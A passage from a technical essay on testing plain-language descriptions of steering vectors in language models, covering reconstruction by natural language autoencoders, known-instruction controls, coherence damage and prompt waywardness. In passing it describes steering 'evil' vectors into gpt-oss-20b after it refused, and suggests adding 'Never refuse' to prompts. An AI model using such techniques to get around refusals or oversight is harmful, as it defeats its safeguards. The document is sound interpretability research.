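The test checks only for a topic. If a vector's concept is "oceans", a verbalization about the sea passes whether the steered model praises the sea, expresses fear of it or mentions it in unrelated text such as recipes. A vector for brevity has no topic, so a tester would have to look for statements about length.

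Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false statements. For the last 50 rounds of training, they added a reward from a judge that compared each verbalization with the document and with likely continuations of it. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, but the verbalizer became less sensitive to steering. They don't explain why. One likely reason is that a steering vector adds something to the activation that isn't in the document, and a verbalizer rewarded for matching the document learns to favor what such a document would normally contain over an injected concept.

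When the reward was applied throughout training, the verbalizations became vague and hedged. For someone describing a steering vector, a higher rate of true statements about the document may not be worth having if the description misses the vector.

### Accurate reconstructions from false text

A verbalization may identify an activation without describing it, as a barcode does for a product. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar system, could use its texts to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers did better than the texts at sorting the same activations into categories.

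An informal study posted online in 2026 took the objection further by corrupting the warm start. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. One began with ordinary summaries from Claude, and the other with summaries in which Claude had been told to make every statement false. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the autoencoders' verbalizations of 1,000 new texts claim by claim, counting a claim as "plausible" if it was true of the text.

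| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE from verbalizations, after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims, after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After joint training, the system that started with false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary system, but it still wrote almost nothing true. The ordinary system's descriptions became less truthful as its reconstructions improved.

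One probable reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly. Another autoencoder, trained using only the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing used no verbalization and gave a reconstructor only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it reached 0.64. When a tester makes a steering vector by subtracting the activations of two texts that end in the same token, information about that token can cancel, so much of what produces a high FVE may be irrelevant to the vector.

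The researchers acknowledge that they used one fairly small, dated model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's setup, which reached an FVE of 0.75 on the same model. They note that the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more truthful, although its FVE was only 0.61. Of its claims, 64% of those about themes were true, as were 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. This makes the study weaker evidence about larger systems, but it supports the point that FVE is a poor measure of truth.

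Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, rather than rising. Differences in the models, data and judges might explain the disagreement. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), warns that verbalizations can be wrong and recommends reading them for themes.

Some evidence supports the method. In the robustness study, when every starting summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, training removed the sentence within 100 rounds. So training discards text that carries no information about the activation, though it may keep a false statement that carries some. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a verbalization hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

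Their best evidence comes from editing the text and observing how the model's behavior changes. At the end of a line of verse, a verbalization suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit and related words to fit a mouse throughout the verbalization, reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference as a steering vector at that token alone. When the vector was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

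Another experiment makes it less convincing that the vector simply made the word "mouse" more likely. The user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizations and steered with the resulting difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, although the edit hadn't introduced any odd numbers. The researchers call this a toy setting, and the original behavior was sensitive to small changes in the prompt. *VERS* (2026) uses the same kind of edit on Qwen3-1.7B to build a fixed steering vector and compares it with a difference-of-means vector.

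### One description under both tests

These edits suggest a way to test an ordinary description by reconstruction. Suppose somebody describes the vector that makes answers short and blunt as "replies like an impatient clerk". The tester adds this description to the verbalizations of some ordinary activations, reconstructs each activation with and without it, and averages the differences. The description's score is the cosine between this average and the steering vector. Unrelated sentences of the same length provide a baseline.

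The tester also prompts the unsteered model with the description "Reply like an impatient clerk" and compares the outputs as before. The two tests could give different results.

If the cosine is high but the prompt fails, the sentence helps the reconstructor approximate the vector but doesn't work as an instruction to the model. For example, the reconstructor may have learned to associate impatient clerks with curt text, while the prompted model might play the clerk literally and complain at length about the queue. The tester can paraphrase the sentence to find out whether the cosine depends on its exact wording. If the cosine stays high, "curt" may be the useful part of the meaning, and the tester could try "Give short, blunt replies" as a prompt. If it drops, the reconstructor was probably using the original wording as a label for the vector.

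If instead the prompt reproduces the steered outputs but the cosine is no better than the baseline, the description is a good guide to what the vector makes the model do, at least on the questions tested. The low cosine may be due to the reconstructor, which was trained on summaries of text, not statements about behavior. Or the description may yield a different vector with the same effect, since many vectors can produce one behavior. Mishra and colleagues also proved that, almost surely, no prompt matches steered activations exactly.

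The vector may also contain something that the test questions didn't bring out. For example, it might make answers blunt everywhere but hostile only when the user disagrees. If none of the questions involved a disagreement, the prompted answers would match the steered ones even though the description missed the hostility. So a low cosine is a reason to try a wider range of questions before accepting the description, but not a reason to reject it.

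If both tests fail, the description may be wrong, or the tests may be too weak to detect that it is right. A vector built from a known instruction can also help distinguish these cases. Suppose a vector was built from the instruction "Give short, blunt replies", and that instruction gets a cosine of only 0.2 with it. Then a cosine of 0.2 for the clerk description is no evidence against that description.

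## Which remaining differences show that the description missed something

Prompted outputs nearly always differ somewhat from steered ones, even after the tester has matched their strength. The description may have left something out, but the difference can also have several other causes that a better description would not remove. For each of these causes, the tester can run a control, an extra comparison that measures how large a difference that cause produces.

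| Cause | Control | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Compare two batches of steered outputs | The two batches differ about as much as steered and prompted outputs do |
| Unequal strength | Sweep the steering coefficient | The difference nearly disappears at a nearby coefficient |
| Poor wording | Paraphrase the instruction | Some paraphrases match much better than others |
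| The model can't or won't follow the instruction | Run known-instruction controls | Correct instructions fall short as well |
| The vector damages the text | Score coherence and add random vectors of equal length | The difference is mostly in broken text |
| The description lacks something | Add the missing content to the prompt | The difference shrinks on new questions |

### Noise, strength and wording

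Comparing two batches of steered outputs generated with different random seeds shows how large a difference chance can produce. If a classifier distinguishes steered from prompted outputs with 54% accuracy and the two steered batches with 53% accuracy, its result gives no reason to think the description missed something.

This control doesn't work for a KL divergence calculated by teacher forcing, because the steered model gives the same text the same probabilities both times and the divergence between the two runs is exactly zero. The result of the test still depends on chance, through which questions the tester chose and which answers the tester sampled. The tester can draw 100 questions with replacement from the 100 in the test, recalculate the fraction of divergence recovered, and repeat this a thousand times. The spread of the results roughly measures the uncertainty.

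A difference in strength between steered and prompted answers shrinks as the steering coefficient approaches the value that best matches the prompt, and grows again beyond it. A difference caused by content missing from the description usually persists across the sweep. For example, if steered answers call the user "friend" and prompted answers never do, that difference will appear at every coefficient high enough to produce the word.

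To check whether wording explains the remaining difference, the tester should compare that difference with the spread among paraphrases of the description. If five paraphrases recover between 57% and 63% of the divergence, a sixth is unlikely to reach 80%. If the tester later adds a phrase to the description, it should go into all five paraphrases, because an improvement in only one could be luck.

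### When the right instruction doesn't work

A correct description can fail as a prompt because the model doesn't follow it. Stolfo and colleagues describe a user who asked for the steps of a software task and added "Do not use the word step." The model's guide still included the phrase "By following these steps". When the researchers kept the instruction and also subtracted a vector for the word "step", the model wrote "this comprehensive guide" instead. "Avoids the word 'step'" therefore accurately describes the subtraction's effect, even though the model didn't follow the same request in the prompt.

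Models also refuse instructions. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to build vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. When the system prompt contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples, so they had no examples to average. They then took an "evil" vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model and added it to the original, which brought out the trait. The remaining refusals appeared in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer.

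Suppose a tester received this vector without a label and correctly described it as "evil". The description prompt would probably recover very little, because the model would refuse it. Adding "Never refuse" might improve the match, but only by removing an obstacle to following the instruction. The tester could also try the prompt on the fine-tuned variant, which presumably follows the instruction, since it supplied the evil examples. A good match there would suggest that the description was right and that refusal caused the poor match in the original model.

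Base models are an extreme case because they have learned only to continue text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) had to adapt the usual way of building vectors because these models haven't learned to follow system prompts. They can still be steered, however. Stolfo and colleagues added vectors from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B to the base version, and these worked better than vectors built on the base version itself. If a description prompt fails on a base model, the description may not be the main reason. A fairer test would present the description as part of a document, such as a note introducing the author of the answers that follow.

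### Building controls from known instructions

A known-instruction control measures how much the effects of a steering vector made from a known instruction differ from the effects of using that instruction as a prompt. The difference includes both the model's failures to follow the instruction and the prompt's token-specific effects, which a constant vector doesn't reproduce.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are convenient controls because each one starts from written instructions. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) gives two example system prompts, "Respond like a strategic planner." and "Do not plan or outline." The model answers under each prompt, and the vector is the difference between the two sets of answers in mean activation over all tokens.

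The recipe can make a correct instruction look worse than it is. Part of the vector's effect may come from the instruction *not* to plan, which the control's prompt leaves out. Stolfo and colleagues avoid this problem in their controls by subtracting activations for the same request without any instruction. Filtering can cause a further mismatch. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* keeps only texts that pass a threshold on two scores. If a model told to be evil refuses half the time, a filter for the trait would remove the refusals before averaging, but the control's prompted outputs would still contain them. The tester should therefore report how many prompted outputs are refusals.

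The control also needs a steering coefficient. For instructions about format, Stolfo and colleagues calculate one from the activations. With $u$ for the vector scaled to length one and $h$ for the current activation, they use

$$c=\bar z-h\cdot u,$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of $h^{+}\cdot u$ over prompts that contain the instruction. Adding $cu$ moves the activation exactly as far along $u$ as those prompts are on average, so the vector has the instruction's own strength in that direction. If the vector under test runs at a much higher strength, the controls should too, because a correct instruction may lose more there.

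The vector can also contain something the instruction doesn't mention. When Stolfo and colleagues checked which tokens each vector favored, the tokens for "answer in Urdu" included "Islam" and "Pakistan", and those for Hindi included "India". They took this as a sign that the vectors had captured the instructions, and it probably is. But if the Urdu vector also makes the model write about Pakistan more often, then "answers in Urdu" is an incomplete description, even though the vector was made from that instruction. Comparing the subjects of steered and prompted answers would show whether this happens.

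Averaging can also remove part of an instruction. In the same study, one type of instruction told the model to end with a particular sentence, which varied from request to request. Stolfo and colleagues think the average probably lost the individual sentences, which made the vector less effective. In a control, the full instruction would then have a larger effect than the vector.

The controls should be built the same way as the vector under test. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran et al., 2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and changed only the texts and tokens used to build the vectors. Steering counted as successful if the answer was readable and showed the target behavior. Vectors built from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behavior succeeded 47.6% of the time, averaged over three models. The success rate fell to 19.8% for vectors averaged over all the tokens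 of answers that displayed the behavior, without the prompt. If nobody knows how the vector under test was made, the tester can build controls in several ways and expect a wider range of results.

Some traits make poor controls because the model already shows them. Zeng and colleagues scored each trait from 0 to 100 and called it "natural" if the unsteered model averaged at least 70 and steering added no more than 10 points. All nine of their traits for AI agents, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering raised their scores by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. When steering has so little effect, the fraction of it that a prompt recovers would mostly reflect noise.

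Traits that started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points are better candidates. Qwen3-8B had 28 of these and gpt-oss-20b had 18, so controls that work on one model may not work on another. Zeng and colleagues also found that adding two vectors together could weaken both traits by more than 20 points. For a description with two parts, such as "short and blunt", it's therefore safer to make the control by building one vector from the combined instruction than by adding two vectors.

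Even reasonable controls can disagree widely. In the multiple-choice results from Panickssery and colleagues shown earlier, the prompts recovered 85% of the vector's effect for corrigibility, 71% for coordination with other AIs, 61% for survival instinct and −8% for hallucination. For myopic reward and refusal, they produced about twice the vector's effect. The prompts and vectors had not been matched for strength. Matching them would narrow the range, but a single control could still be very misleading.

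A percentage can mean little when there are few data, as a small exploratory experiment shows. In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) compared a 609-word document defining an AI agent's identity with a steering vector derived from the document and its paraphrases. He put five questions to Llama 3.1 8B and used keywords to check each answer for five behaviors. Answers averaged 1.40 behaviors out of 5 with neither the document nor the vector, 2.00 with the document in the context, and 1.80 with the vector at its best coefficient.

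Over five questions, the averages correspond to 7 keyword matches at baseline, 10 with the document and 9 with the vector. The vector therefore achieved two-thirds of the document's effect, but its entire gain was two matches. Answers about memory account for a gain of two on their own, and the document's commands, which the agent was supposed to write in a special format, never appeared. At the highest coefficient, the score fell to 0.40 and the text was incoherent. The same experiment on Gemma 2 9B was uninterpretable because that model's chat format has no place for a system prompt.

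### Damage done by the vector

If a remaining difference is incoherent text, a description of a trait should not have to explain it. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much incoherent text is produced by Auto Steer, a steering tool from the company Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a request such as "be funny", generates examples with and without the behavior, finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and changes the values of those features.

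The researchers used 14 such requests with 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and GPT-4o-mini rated the text from 1 to 5 for coherence and for the requested behavior.

| Condition | 8B: behavior | 8B: coherence | 8B: correct answers | 70B: behavior | 70B: coherence | 70B: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
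| No request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64% | 3.09 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66% | 3.11 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46% | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 53% | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79% |

(The models are Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.)

Auto Steer roughly halved the smaller model's coherence score, while prompting left it unchanged. However, the prompts also changed behavior much less, recovering only 36% of Auto Steer's effect in the 8B model and 4% in the 70B model. A prompt that barely changes a model's behavior can't reduce its coherence much, so the table doesn't show how the two methods compare at equal strength. Sprejer and colleagues tested only Auto Steer's default setting, and note that a weaker one might preserve more coherence. Because the requests are known instructions, the behavior results also serve as a known-instruction control.

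A reader can mistake damage to the model for the content of a steering vector. When Auto Steer made the 8B model "educational", its MMLU accuracy fell from 66.1% to 24.7%. That is about what a model would get by guessing on four-option questions, whereas a capable model trying to be wrong should score far lower. The researchers counted missing answers as wrong, so part of the fall may come from texts that never reached an answer. Somebody who read the steered answers might reasonably describe the vector as "gives wrong answers". As a prompt, that description would probably produce fluent, confident errors, which a coherence score would immediately separate from the steered text.

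Random vectors help show whether the damage comes from the size of the change or from its direction. The tester draws each entry from a normal distribution, rescales the vector to the length of the steering vector, and adds it at the same layer and tokens. In a model with 4,096 entries per activation, the cosine between a random vector and the steering vector is typically about 0.016 in absolute value, so the random vector contains almost none of the trait. If several random vectors lower coherence as much as the steering vector does, any change of that size would cause the damage, and the description needn't account for it.

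If random vectors do little harm, the cause is less clear, because models can be more sensitive to some directions than to others. A fairer control might reuse the texts used to build the steering vector. The tester shuffles the "with" and "without" labels, recomputes the difference of means, and rescales it to the original length. The resulting vector points in a direction in which real activations vary, but it has no consistent relation to the trait.

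The behavior itself also causes some loss of quality. A one-sentence answer leaves things out, whether a vector or an instruction caused it. Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about what a good response to each request should contain, and used the share of "yes" answers as a quality score. Steering without a text instruction lowered the score slightly more than the text instruction did, and only that extra loss counts as damage from the vector.

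Once the tester knows which answers are incoherent, the simplest approach is to report the fraction recovered with and without them. If leaving them out raises the fraction from 45% to 70%, nearly half of the apparent shortfall came from incoherence. The tester should still report how often answers are incoherent, because anyone who plans to use the vector will want to know.

### Dividing up the difference

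In an invented example, a vector makes a model's advice pessimistic, and somebody describes it as "gives pessimistic advice". The average KL divergence between steered and unsteered outputs is 0.50 nats per token. Prompting the unsteered model with the description lowers this to 0.20, a 60% reduction.

The tester then runs four known-instruction controls at the same layer and a similar strength. The correct instructions recover 66%, 72%, 78% and 84%, averaging 75%. The description recovers less than any of them, which suggests that it is missing something. The tester rereads the outputs and notices that steered answers use shorter sentences than prompted ones. Adding "and uses short sentences" to the instruction lowers the divergence to 0.14 nats and raises recovery to 72%.

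| Part of the divergence | Share |
|---|---|
| Recovered by the original description | 60% |
| Recovered by adding "uses short sentences" | 12% |
| Still short of the controls' average | 3% |
| Lost by correct instructions, on average | 25% |

The original description therefore left out something that accounts for 12 points. Its wording can't explain the 25 points at the bottom, because correct instructions lose about as much. The remaining 3 points are too few to interpret when the controls differ by as much as 18 points.

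The controls give only a range for the maximum that words can recover, because each control uses a different vector. The revised description shows that the maximum for this vector is at least 72%, but it could be 73% or 90%. If it is 90%, the description still lacks something substantial, and we couldn't tell from the controls. More controls would help establish what is typical, but they still couldn't determine the maximum for this vector.

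The 12 points, a share of the divergence, measure how much this phrase improves this description at this steering strength. If the description had already included "blunt", the model would probably have written shorter sentences anyway, and mentioning them might have added only 4 points. The figure also doesn't mean that the phrase accounts for 12% of the behavior, because divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference.

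### What counts as an omission

A remaining difference is evidence that the description missed something if the difference is systematic, it appears on new questions, someone can name it, and naming it in the prompt makes it smaller.

A difference between the prompted and steered outputs shows that the description missed something if it recurs across many answers and is larger than the difference between two batches of steered outputs. One answer that mentions a dead goldfish is not a reason to add goldfish to the description. An added phrase has to be tested on new questions, because someone who tries 20 candidate phrases will usually find one that seems to help by chance.

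Naming the difference makes it possible to test. "The steered answers don't acknowledge the user's feelings" is more useful than "the steered answers feel colder", because a second person can check it against the texts and a model can follow it as an instruction. The name should also describe the steered text itself, since "less like the prompted version" would be true of any difference.

The last condition is the most informative, but a prompt can improve for reasons unrelated to what the added words say. Almost any addition changes the output a little, so the tester should also try an irrelevant one of about the same length, such as "and uses plain vocabulary". In the invented example, if that raised recovery from 60% to 70%, there would be little reason to attribute the 72% to short sentences.

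It also helps to add the same phrase to the prompts in the known-instruction controls. If "uses short sentences" improves all of those as well, steering at this layer may shorten sentences whatever the vector represents, and the phrase would then describe a side effect of steering. This is still worth telling a user of the vector, but it isn't specific to a vector for pessimistic advice. "Never refuse" would probably show the same pattern on a model that rejects many instructions.

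A difference that meets only some of the conditions may still come from an omission. For example, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to elicit answers to which Gemini assigns high probability. That description of the behavior is accurate, but a small model has no obvious way to follow it as an instruction. If a vector had the same effect, a description that didn't mention Gemini's probabilities would be incomplete, even though adding them to the prompt might not improve the match.

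### A stable difference that nobody can name

The hardest case to interpret is a difference that a classifier keeps detecting in new batches of questions, but that no one can describe and no added phrase reduces. The model may be doing something that words can't describe, researchers may not have searched well enough for the right words, or vectors may act differently from prompts.

A weak search is the most ordinary of these explanations and should be considered first. People tend to notice topics and tone, and overlook sentence rhythm or the frequency of common words. The word lists and automatic comparisons described earlier can find differences that a reader misses, but they miss some too. A failed search is therefore informative only if the same method can find known differences of similar size. To check this, the tester can take a vector with a good description, delete half of the description,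 and see whether the search recovers it.

If the difference comes from how vectors act, it should also appear with vectors unrelated to the trait. The tester can train a classifier to distinguish steered from prompted outputs on several known-instruction controls, then apply it to the vector under test without further training. If it still separates the two kinds of text, it has learned a difference that steering generally produces. Mishra and colleagues proved that steered activations almost surely match no prompt exactly, which makes such a difference plausible but doesn't establish that it is visible in the text.

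Another way to tell the explanations apart is to train a new word on the steered outputs, as Hewitt and colleagues did for other behaviors. Like a description, the new word is part of the model's context, but its embedding can take values that no ordinary word has. If the new word removes the difference and no description does, the context can produce the missing behavior, and the problem is finding ordinary words for it. If the new word fails too, vectors and prompts may differ in a way that no wording can remove, or the training may have been inadequate.

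The existing results are mixed. Mishra and colleagues could not reproduce steered text with up to 15 optimized artificial tokens, but in the LessWrong experiment on the "evil" vector, a single new word scored 80 for evil, compared with 93 for the vector itself. These experiments used different models, vectors and measures, so they don't show how often the context prevents a match.

The claim that a behavior can't be described is more credible if a new word reproduces the behavior, the controls don't show the same difference, and a search that can find known omissions finds nothing. People can recognize some things they can't describe, such as a friend's voice on the telephone. A steering vector could produce a style like that, especially if it averages many unlike examples and so matches no single instruction anyone would write.

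Even then, the evidence shows only that nobody has found a description of reasonable length. A list of 500 small habits might reproduce the style well, but few people would call it a description. Examples can also convey what a definition can't, so a tester could put some steered outputs in the context to see whether the model imitates the style. If it does, a report on the vector could include the examples and say that the description is incomplete.

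### Passes that should count as failures

The opposite error is to accept a prompt that reproduces the steered outputs without describing them. "Lack" may have been such a prompt for single-sentence answers, and evil-twin prompts are clearer cases because most of their text is gibberish. Prompts in plain English can have the same problem. "Answer like Calvin Coolidge" might reproduce a brevity vector because Coolidge, an American president, was known for saying little, but a reader who had never heard of him would learn nothing from the prompt.

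Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, studied a related problem with continuous prompts. These are sequences of artificial embeddings that researchers train to make a model perform a task. To read one as text, they replace each embedding with the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest, as measured by the dot product. Khashabi and colleagues deliberately looked for prompts that solved a task but read as something unrelated. They minimized

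$$\ell(p)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert p-e\rVert^{2}}{L},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the error on the task, $e$ holds the embeddings of the unrelated text, $L$ is its length in tokens, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the training pulls the prompt toward that text.

Using GPT-2 Large, the researchers made prompts for five classification tasks match 62 unrelated texts. Making a prompt match at least 94% of the chosen text reduced accuracy by less than 2% on average. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, even though it matched, word for word, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated movie reviews but read as a line of computer code. When the researchers instead pulled the prompts toward correct definitions of the tasks, accuracy fell by about the same amount, so matching a correct definition gave no advantage over matching an unrelated text.

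This is possible because infinitely many embeddings share the same nearest token, and the model responds to their exact values. Very short prompts have fewer values to adjust, and with only four tokens the match with the chosen text fell below 60%. In some imperfect matches, the wrong words were related to the real task. For example, one prompt for sorting news contained "Category", and one for rating reviews contained "terrible".

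The result shows that a fluent reading of a trained embedding can be unrelated to what the embedding does. The same caution applies, less directly, to reading a steering vector from the tokens it favors, as with "Pakistan" for the Urdu vector. But the result doesn't show that a false description can pass a round-trip test, because Khashabi and colleagues never gave the model the unrelated texts as ordinary prompts. An instruction to combine two facts would be very unlikely to make GPT-2 sort news articles, so a round trip would probably show that the reading is false.

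Using a description as a prompt would reveal that it missed a behavior only if the test covered that behavior. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a continuous prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt reads as a harmless definition of the task but discriminates against a minority group. If no applicant in the test belongs to that group, the harmless text could produce the same rankings as the trained prompt, and the description would pass.

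A tester can catch a prompt that works without describing the vector by paraphrasing it so that it means the same thing to a person. "Give short, curt answers" should still work when reworded as "Reply briefly and brusquely", but a garbled prompt has no meaning to preserve. "Lack" would be a harder case, since people may disagree about what counts as a paraphrase of it. Trying the prompt on another model is less useful here, because "lack" also shortened Gemini's answers and many evil twins worked on models other than the one that produced them.

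A more direct check is to give the description to people who haven't seen any steered text. They read pairs of answers to new questions, one steered and one unsteered, and choose the one that better fits the description. If they do no better than chance, but prompting with the description recovers most of the divergence, the description controls the model's output without helping readers understand what the vector does.
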